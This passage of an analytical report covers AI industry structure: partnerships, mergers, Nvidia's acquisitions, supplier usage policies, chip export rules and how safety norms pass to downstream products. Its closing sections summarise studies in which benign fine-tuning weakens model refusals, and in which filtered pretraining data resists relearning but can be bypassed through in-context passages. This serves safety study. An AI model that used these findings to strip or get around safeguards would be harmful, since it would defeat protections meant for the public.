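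The report lists reduced access to computing for other developers and higher switching costs as areas to watch, but it does not find that either had happened. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) approves the factual part of the report but dismisses those concerns as speculation from a quick study of three partnerships. Ferguson also thought AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the big technology companies' dominance. His criticism of the evidence is fair, although companies' own documents about contracts and motives are better evidence than most outsiders have.

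The closest partnership loosened in April 2026, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models. Under the new terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. New products still ship first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't and chooses not to support them. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

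In February, Amazon had already agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that also added $100 billion over eight years to OpenAI's existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, as index.vn reports. The new Microsoft terms also removed the risk that Microsoft would sue over the Amazon deal. OpenAI now depends on several clouds instead of one, and the Amazon deal repeats the circular pattern on a larger scale.

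Anthropic also sells through several clouds. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Claude then became available on all three of the largest clouds, so none of them can offer it exclusively. An independent laboratory that outgrows its first partner can therefore escape exclusivity, though a smaller developer might not be able to.

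### Nvidia moves towards its customers

Nvidia holds $99 billion of stakes in other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These stakes secure demand for its chips and give it a share of the profit if value moves from chips to models. They could also discourage customers from designing competing chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both started chip projects anyway.

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the model-hosting site Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, and its chief executive had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*.

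NVIDIA promises that the site, which has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, will stay open to every model builder and will not require NVIDIA chips. A new owner could still favour its own hardware without banning others', for example by making a model run on NVIDIA chips with one click and leaving AMD's users to sort out the software themselves.

If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it would have a financial incentive to steer developers toward its own chips. Hugging Face's yearly revenue is about 0.14 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in its latest reported quarter. If steering raised those sales by even half a percent, the gain would outweigh the loss of every paying Hugging Face customer. But Hugging Face is fairly easy to replace, so heavy-handed steering would soon send developers to another site. Subtle steering is the more plausible danger, and outsiders would find it hard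 to prove.

Nvidia has also paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hire its top executives. It bought Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers. In October 2026 it was in talks to take over Reflection AI, an open-weight developer, or to invest more in it.

### Laboratories move in both directions

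Upstream, the laboratories are designing their own chips. Like Google's TPUs, these chips reduce dependence on Nvidia but probably not on TSMC or the memory makers.

Downstream, large firms most want to own the program developers work in all day. SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor, combining an AI laboratory with a popular coding tool. Moonshot stands to lose a prominent customer once Cursor stops building on Moonshot's Kimi model. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, which makes software for running JavaScript, and uses it in its own coding tool. Three months earlier, OpenAI paid $1.1 billion in shares for Statsig, a product-testing company.

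These purchases give a laboratory engineers, software and a direct route to users. They also turn neutral tools into tools owned by a competitor. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (2026), Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that control of the infrastructure will decide whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies build future applications. Bun's code is open source, so anyone can copy it and continue the project, which limits what Anthropic could do to a rival that uses it.

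### When a merger helps users

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, worked out when a merger between a model developer and its customer would help users. In their model, an application company adapts a developer's model for two periods. A second developer arrives in period two with a low fee. Adapting a model well costs money, but the company gets better at adapting a model that it has already used. Its cost of reaching quality $Q$ in period two is

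$$\frac{cQ^2}{(1+k\alpha_1)(1+\eta_2)}$$

if it stays with the first developer. Here $c$ sets the basic cost, $\alpha_1$ is how much people used the application in period one, and $\eta_2$ is how open the model is to adaptation. The number $k$ measures how much the company learns that applies only to this model. If it switches, that knowledge is worthless, but anything the first developer made public still helps.

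A merger removes the licence fee, so the company adapts the model more and people use the application more. In the main version, though, the merged company must keep using its own model even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. The table shows the results of Xu and colleagues' formulas for three values of $k$, using the numbers from one of their illustrations.

| | Separate firms | Merged, k = 0.05 | Merged, k = 0.15 | Merged, k = 0.18 |
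|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in period one | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Use in period two | 14.1 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| Joint profit of the two firms | 43.4 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Users' gain | 103.8 | 53.2 | 92.8 | 107.7 |

The separate application company switches to the newcomer in all three cases, so its column doesn't change. The merger hurts both the firms and their users when there is little model-specific learning, and benefits both when there is a lot. In the middle column, the merger raises the firms' profit by 2.5 but leaves users worse off by 11. The firms would want to merge in that case, and an authority would be wrong to take their enthusiasm as a sign of efficiency.

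The result depends on the merged company refusing to use the rival's model. When Xu and colleagues let the company use that model for some of its work, any loss from the merger shrinks. Regulators might therefore care less about who owns a coding tool than about whether it still offers competing models. The analysis also assumes that both developers' models are equally capable before anyone adapts them. If the newcomer's model were better, being tied to the old one would harm users more.

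### When competition between applications helps

Even if application companies stay separate, competition between them may not benefit users. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study two firms, such as makers of legal assistants, that fine-tune the same supplier's model with their own data. The supplier charges for the fine-tuning and for each query. More data makes the product better but costs more to prepare and process.

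Regulators can strengthen price competition, for example by banning hidden fees. Prices then fall, but each firm also earns less from a better product and uses less data to improve it. The supplier cuts its fine-tuning fee in response, which only partly makes up for this when costs are low. In the model, the users' gain from two identical firms is

$$(1 + \alpha + V - p)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the quality of the base model, $V$ is the improvement from fine-tuning and $p$ is the price.

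Tougher price competition can leave users worse off, as an example with invented numbers and $\alpha$ set to zero shows. When fine-tuning is cheap, firms do a lot of it. If competition then cuts $p$ from 0.90 to 0.80 but also cuts $V$ from 0.50 to 0.35, the users' gain falls from 0.36 to about 0.30. When fine-tuning is expensive, there is less quality to lose. If competition cuts $p$ from 0.75 to 0.65 and $V$ from 0.10 to 0.08, the users' gain rises from about 0.12 to 0.18.

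Price competition therefore helps users only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Quality competition always helps them, because application firms use more data and the supplier sometimes also charges less per query. Regulators can encourage competition on quality by punishing exaggerated claims and making products easier to compare on quality. Application firms may resist this because it lowers their profits and raises the supplier's.

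As computing gets cheaper, a price policy that once helped users could start to hurt them. But the economic model has only one supplier, so application firms in it can't take their data to a competing AI model. Many real firms can, and that option would itself put pressure on the supplier's fees.

### What competition authorities are doing

The US Justice Department is examining whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals, as Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department is also examining whether Nvidia arranged the Groq deal as a licence to avoid a merger review. Both inquiries run alongside an investigation of Nvidia's conduct that began under President Biden.

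Officials also want to know whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors too, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. This could extend Nvidia's power over a scarce product to others that face more competition. The questions are not evidence that Nvidia did this, and such investigations often take years.

As of December 1, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to chipmakers and has begun to compete with some of them in data-centre chips. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) also reports that EU officials were then scrutinising Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open, that ten civil-society groups had asked European authorities to investigate, and that France had its own case against Nvidia.

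Hugging Face is too small for an automatic EU review, which normally requires at least two of the companies to have EU sales above €250 million each. The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, another small company, after Italy referred it, and approved it in December 2024. Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review the purchase, and the EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. A win for Nvidia would make it harder for the Commission to examine purchases of small companies that hold important positions.

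Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed all three partnerships in the FTC's study but did not open a full investigation into any of them. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's deal with Anthropic was too small in Britain to qualify for merger review, and that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic for its deal to qualify. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control. Merger law generally requires a change of control, but a cloud company can gain a lot from equity, exclusivity and spending commitments without taking control.

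### The case for letting firms integrate

Defenders of integration argue that it removes the double margin and that large owners can spend more on development. The think tank AEI cites research in which mergers in industries such as hard drives and cloud computing often coincided with more spending on research. Other studies found that technology bought by large companies often became more widely used and cited afterwards. The prospect of a sale can also encourage people to start companies.

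That evidence has a selection problem, because large companies tend to buy technology that already looks promising, and some of that technology would have spread anyway. The evidence is also of little use for judging mergers in which the buyer controls a bottleneck, the kind that worries competition authorities most.

The stronger point in defence of integration is that the AI market is still competitive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another, Google sells chips to its competitors, and OpenAI negotiated its way out of an exclusive contract with one of the world's largest companies. These examples make it hard to argue that integrated firms have already closed the market. But this competition depends on customers being able to find another large supplier and the money to pay for it.

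### What a bust would do

That money could run out. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railroads with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems.

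The same could happen in AI if sales grew more slowly than companies planned. Those that had borrowed to buy chips or signed long data-centre leases would still owe the money. They would have to sell assets cheaply, and the most likely buyers would be companies with income from elsewhere, such as advertising or office software. AI Now Institute researchers similarly argue that big firms' wealth lets them outlast early losses.

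Suppose five cloud providers each have a fifth of a market, for an HHI of 2,000. If two fail and the strongest buys both, its share rises to 60 percent and the HHI rises to 4,400. A competition authority might approve the purchases on the grounds that the failing companies would otherwise close, so concentration could rise quickly even under existing merger rules.

A bust would hurt the big companies too. Several are spending more on data-centre equipment than their operations bring in. Nvidia would lose sales while its stakes in customers lost value, and it might have to pay rent it had guaranteed for them. Companies that had borrowed less, including some outside AI, might then be better able to buy.

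Past busts also left useful assets behind. After the telecoms crash of 2000, newcomers could rent fibre-optic capacity cheaply for years. AI chips lose value much faster than cables. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models might be the lasting asset instead. Anyone could keep using the models already released, whoever bought the data centres, but somebody would still have to pay to train the next ones.

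## What gives a supplier the power to set rules for its customers?

A supplier can set rules when its customers would lose more by leaving than by complying. That depends mostly on how good the alternatives are and whether they come with the same rule. Most AI suppliers can impose only rules that burden their customers lightly, because a burdensome rule holds only when whoever imposes it controls a bottleneck. Card networks control one for websites, and the US government controls one for advanced chips.

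### The price of leaving

Suppose a supplier's new rule would cost a customer $3 million a year in lost sales and extra work. Moving to a rival without the rule would cost $2 million, mostly for rewriting software and retraining staff, so the customer leaves and recovers that cost within eight months. But if every rival has the same rule, moving still costs $2 million and saves nothing, so the customer stays and complies.

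Over one year, the customer complies when

$$c < s + c'$$

where $c$ is the cost of the supplier's rule, $s$ is the cost of switching, including any loss of quality, and $c'$ is what the rules at the best alternative would cost. In the first case $c$ is 3 and the right-hand side is 2 + 0. In the second it is 2 + 3. A rival's weaker rule helps too. If the rival's version cost the customer $1.5 million, leaving would cost $3.5 million in all, and the stricter supplier would keep the customer.

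A customer usually pays the switching cost once but pays for the rule every year. A customer that expected to need the part for four years would switch even if switching cost $10 million, since the rule would cost it $12 million over that time.

The customer can also break the rule secretly. Suppose that losing the service without warning would cost it $10 million. If it sees a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $1 million, and a customer that cares only about money will cheat if complying costs more than that. At 40 percent, the expected loss is $4 million, and the customer will comply if complying costs less. A supplier that can't see what its customers do therefore has less power than its market position suggests.

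### What one supplier's ban does to the whole market

Suppose a supplier with 30 percent of sales bans a use, and 90 percent of that use moves to its rivals. If $m$ is the supplier's share and $d$ is the fraction that moves, the use falls across the market by

$$m(1-d) = 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03$$

or 3 percent. The supplier could truthfully announce that it had ended the practice on its own service while 97 percent of it continued.

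That calculation assumes that the banned use is spread across suppliers in proportion to their sales. A use that needs the newest frontier model might be more concentrated. If one laboratory supplied 80 percent of that use, and only 30 percent of its share could move to other suppliers, its ban would cut the use by 56 percent. A ban on spam would achieve very little, because almost any open-weight model can write it.

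When a component becomes a commodity, more companies use it, but its seller has less power to attach conditions. Suppose ten companies use one model and would each lose $5 million by leaving it, while 1,000 companies use another and could each replace it for $10,000. If rival suppliers have no similar rules, the first supplier can impose a rule that costs each customer almost $5 million, while the second can only impose one that costs each customer less than $10,000. So a safety-minded supplier that cuts its price and makes its model easy to adopt may gain users but lose power over them. A commodity supplier could require customers to log what their agents do, because logging costs so little, but it probably could not require them to spend weeks testing every new product.

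### Usage policies

Suppliers set most of their rules through usage policies, which customers accept when they open an account. Suppliers run software that flags suspicious requests, and their staff can then warn or suspend the customer.

In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. Delphi took the chatbot down, but a founder of the political group behind it told The Washington Post that he had already asked Delphi to rebuild it with open-source models. OpenAI's enforcement was unusually easy because the chatbot was public and a reporter had asked about it.

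Large customers have more room to resist, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic sought limits on military uses of Claude.

### Refusing to sell

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any company that owners from a barred region control, wherever it operates, including any company they own more than 50 percent of. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data with intelligence services, and that these companies could distil its models to compete with American companies. Preventing distillation also protects Anthropic's sales.

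TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue Anthropic could lose from the ban in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had just reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent of its revenue.

Anthropic's restriction on sales to Chinese firms was new in that it applied an ownership test. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) points out that OpenAI's products were also unavailable there.

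Leaving was easy for the largest of the barred companies. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among those the ban could affect, and all three train their own models. Dawn adds that the absence of American products had spurred the growth of Chinese ones. A supplier that refuses to sell can therefore lose influence over time, because its refusal helps competitors grow.

The laboratories have had more success in stopping customers from copying their models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but delayed it and released GLM-5.4 instead, building on an existing model a quarter of that size. A person familiar with the work attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI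 and Anthropic. This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits the compliance condition. A developer that wants to copy the best models has only two or three to choose from, whereas a company that wants to summarise letters has many alternatives to Claude.

### Withdrawing a service

Losing a service hurts more than never having had it, because the customer has already built on it. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibited this, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services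 for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Microsoft promises not to read customers' content in such investigations, so it searched its own accounts, internal documents and messages instead. These contained evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not reach. A cloud company that keeps its privacy promises may often depend on journalists or whistleblowers to learn that a customer is breaking its rules.

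The unit also had an alternative to Microsoft. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not answer the newspaper's questions or acknowledge a request from the digital-rights group EFF. If the unit moved all the data to Amazon, Microsoft's decision would have delayed the unit, cost it money, and changed which company stored the calls.

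### Licences and defaults

A developer that releases an open-weight model can attach conditions to the download, but it has no account to suspend if someone breaks them. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use. In 2024, Chinese researchers, including some at a People's Liberation Army institute, described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised when Reuters reported it that November, but could do little else.

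Licences are easier to enforce against companies that have assets and a public product. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Anyone can check whether such a product displays the name, and Moonshot could sue its owner if it doesn't. A developer can also train limits into the model itself, and these may remain effective after download better than the licence does.

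A supplier can set technical defaults without the customer's agreement. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, Nvidia sold its RTX 3060 with software that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved mining speed. Gamers had no reason to notice the limit, but miners lost money every hour it worked, which gave them a strong incentive to defeat it. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash offered software that restored full speed. AI defaults probably also stop casual users much more often than people with money at stake.

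### How card networks changed the rules of online stores

In 2025, payment companies forced changes at websites that had resisted other pressure for years. Steam, the largest store for PC games, removed some adult games in July and banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. About a week later itch.io, a smaller store for independent games, hid all its adult games from search. It soon restored the free ones, which involve no payment.

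An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had urged payment companies to act over games depicting rape and incest. Mastercard said it had not required restrictions on any game site. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had never contacted it directly, but that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could damage its brand. Mastercard writes rules for banks, which pass them to processors, which pass them to stores. A processor may well be stricter than Mastercard intended, since excess caution loses it only a small fee, while leniency risks a penalty.

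Suppose a store sells $100 million of games a year, and customers pay for $70 million of that by card. Removing the disputed games would cost the store $2 million in annual sales. If it kept them and lost card payments, it would lose $7 million even if 90 percent of its card customers found another way to pay.

Few AI suppliers have as much power over their customers as Visa has over stores. In a 2024 lawsuit, the US Justice Department put Visa's share of US debit transactions above 60 percent. A store can't replace Visa with Mastercard, because its customers carry particular cards. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped, so a store that loses one processor may struggle to find another. By contrast, people who use an AI hiring tool rarely care which model runs it, so the toolmaker can change models without losing users. Nvidia is harder to replace, but a chip seller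 doesn't ordinarily see what its customers run.

Even payment companies can set rules that a customer will refuse. Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models, banned several kinds of extreme sexual content in April 2025 under pressure from payment companies, and in May it banned models that imitate real people. Its card processor dropped it anyway, because it still allowed AI-generated explicit images. Civitai had accepted the less burdensome rules, but it kept those images and asked its users to pay in other ways.

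### When a government uses the bottleneck

Chips and the machines that make them are the hardest AI inputs to replace, and governments have set some of the strictest conditions on their use. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded in part by renting the same chips in other countries, which the US tried to stop with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing controls.

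Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a US licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, while frontier laboratories use hundreds of thousands.

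Operators also can't stay below the rule's threshold by splitting the work between linked sites. The rule still applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips, or if another manufacturer has built the chips into its own product. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, except in deals with qualifying American companies.

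A data-centre operator that complies with the rule will lose some Chinese customers, but refusing could cut off its access to advanced chips. Buying from AMD or Google instead of Nvidia wouldn't help, because the rule covers chips by performance, whatever the brand, so every good alternative comes with the same rule.

Within days, Moonshot gave up a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them for a year. As noted earlier, losing all overseas computing could double the wait between Moonshot's major releases. The Business Times says the rule could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

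These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and buyers got around earlier controls. A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3 (Stan (2026), in *White House*), though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Huang told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Even a government that controls the best chips has trouble enforcing a rule on buyers it can't identify.

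### What Nvidia wants

Nvidia wants as much of the world as possible to use its chips. In his written testimony for the same hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He defended open models as a way for researchers to examine AI and improve its safety. Open models also help Nvidia sell chips, since anyone who downloads one needs hardware to run it.

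CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes the company's campaign for permission to sell more to China. Nvidia's data-centre business sells about $10 million of equipment every 12 minutes. Nvidia also opposed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for chips across much of the world. The November rule formally repealed most of it.

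Location checks are a harder case for the company. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. In its toughest version, a chip would send a signal when it comes online. One way to check such a signal is to time the chip's reply to a server. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of its request, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable, which rules out Beijing.

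The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed the tool against smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

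Nvidia's public objection is stronger when the proposal is a remote off-switch. Its security chief argued in August 2025 that any hidden control would be a flaw hackers could exploit. Customers might also leave. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that summer over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. If Nvidia's chips were the only ones that reported their location, some buyers would have a new reason to try Huawei's. A law covering every American chip designer would at least keep Nvidia from losing those buyers to AMD.

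Anthropic supports strong export controls, and it competes with the Chinese laboratories that would lose chips. Both companies' public arguments match their commercial interests, but that doesn't prove either argument wrong.

### Do developers' intentions matter much?

Some writers on AI safety think the intentions of AI developers will have little effect on the values of future AI systems. They expect AI to improve gradually, with no single "first" general AI whose makers could fix its values for everyone. Companies have to obey the law and give customers what they want, or lose them to competitors. Market forces and regulation already shape commercial models, and these writers see no reason for that to stop as models get more capable. If they are right, market structure and legal institutions deserve more attention than the character of the people who run the laboratories.

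The image generator Stable Diffusion supports this view. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained that the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the company loosened it for version 2.1 two weeks later. Steam's new rule came from payment companies, and the cancellation of Moonshot's deal came from a government.

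The writers concede that training costs could leave very few developers, that a government could take over AI development, and that developers may become rich enough to influence politics. Their critics add that a company with a large enough lead might gain power that neither customers nor states could check.

Customers also put pressure on a developer only over things they care about. A safety rule that blocks one request in a million hardly affects most customers, so the developer can keep it even in a very competitive market. Customers may not object when a product harms someone else, either. Unit 8200 was a paying customer, and the pressure on Microsoft came from journalists and its own employees.

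## What passes from a shared model to the products built on it?

A supplier can build a norm into a model, but how long the norm lasts depends on how the supplier does it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is easily undone, and customers often weaken the refusals by accident while adapting the model to harmless work. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has a much longer-lasting effect, but it also denies that knowledge to customers who have good uses for it. Products also inherit the model's faults, so products from many companies can fail together.

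### Fairness in the base model

In April 2025, Cen and co-authors published an experiment on what happens downstream when a supplier trains a model to be fair. The model classified birds in photographs as waterbirds or landbirds. Waterbirds appeared in front of water twice as often as in front of land, so the model could use the background to guess the type of bird. The background stood in for a trait that a fair model should ignore, such as sex or race in a hiring tool.

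The researchers first trained a supplier's model to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \alpha \times \text{unfairness}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the penalty for unfairness, from 0 to 25.6. They then acted as the customer and retrained the model's last layer on new photographs, with a fairness penalty of the customer's own. They used three definitions of fairness. One of them, for example, requires the model to answer "waterbird" equally often for both backgrounds. With 20 random starts for the supplier's model, they trained more than 10,000 models in all.

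The stronger the supplier's penalty, the more accuracy the customer had to give up for a given level of fairness. The supplier's definition of fairness also affected the results more than the customer's did.

Cen and co-authors also proved, for a simplified model, that the customer can undo the supplier's fairness at a price. The supplier's model computes features $\phi_i$ of a picture and adds them up with weights $w_i$. The customer chooses new weights $r_i$ but has to use the same features:

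$$f_{\text{supplier}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x), \qquad f_{\text{customer}}(x) = \sum_i r_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

Suppose the supplier's training makes one feature respond to the background only a tenth as strongly as before. The customer can restore the old response by giving that feature ten times the weight, but this also magnifies everything else the feature responds to. The customer's product may therefore lose the supplier's fairness and still perform worse than it would have without that training.

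The experiment measured only the trade-off, so the claim that customers can undo fairness rests on the proof and earlier studies. Real customers can retrain more than the last layer, which would leave them less restricted.

### How refusals wear off

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this training survives ordinary adaptation. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, on harmless material such as general instructions, coding tasks and maths problems. They then gave each of the 138 resulting models 288 harmful requests. Fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with by at least 10 percentage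 points in 84 of the models.

The table shows that share for four of the models when the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, where refusals weakened | After, where refusals held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
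| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

Training on general instructions weakened refusals much more than training on maths problems or medical exam questions. Retraining all of Llama's parameters weakened them further, raising its compliance to between 53.5 and 84.4 percent. Runs that differed only in their random seed gave results up to 26 points apart, so a customer can't tell from its training data whether refusals will survive and has to test the finished model.

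*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on maths problems alone substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, while Cao and colleagues found almost no change in the same model. Differences in training or in the safety tests may explain the different results. *RefusalGuard* also describes a fine-tuning method that preserves safety much better, so a customer who knows about the problem can avoid much of the damage.

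Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. The classifiers worked just as well on all 138 fine-tuned models when applied to activity at the end of the request, even for the model that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. The signal had weakened only at the start of the answer. The fine-tuned models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer led to a refusal. A supplier might therefore be able to restore refusals without reteaching the model to recognize harmful requests.

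### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable approach is to filter the pre-training data, the general text from which a model first learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and dropped about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. Another version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. Filtering increased training computation by less than 1 percent, and the models did no worse on other subjects.

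The researchers then tried to train the filtered models on the missing material. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly broke an alternative safeguard that the team had added after training.

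That is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is a small obstacle to a well-funded group. The attempts took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Even at the late-November price of the newer B300, that would cost less than $250, and a government could spend thousands of times as much.

Later work suggests that filtering training data is more effective for larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability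 of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, after viral proteins were filtered out, the lost ability was harder to recover in larger models.

Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This addresses a common worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it has no knowledge of.

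*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that works against learning the unwanted subject, which makes the subject harder to teach back. Its experiments also used medicine as the stand-in, and its models had at most about 1 billion parameters. None of these experiments used a model close to frontier size. Researchers also disagree about why filtering works. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information can't be the whole explanation, so removing the data doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn the subject.

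Filtering has two further limits. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a product with a search tool might get around the filter. Also, like the fair bird classifier, a filtered model limits every customer, whatever their intentions, so a vaccine company that builds on one loses the same knowledge that a terrorist would.

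### Hosted and downloaded models

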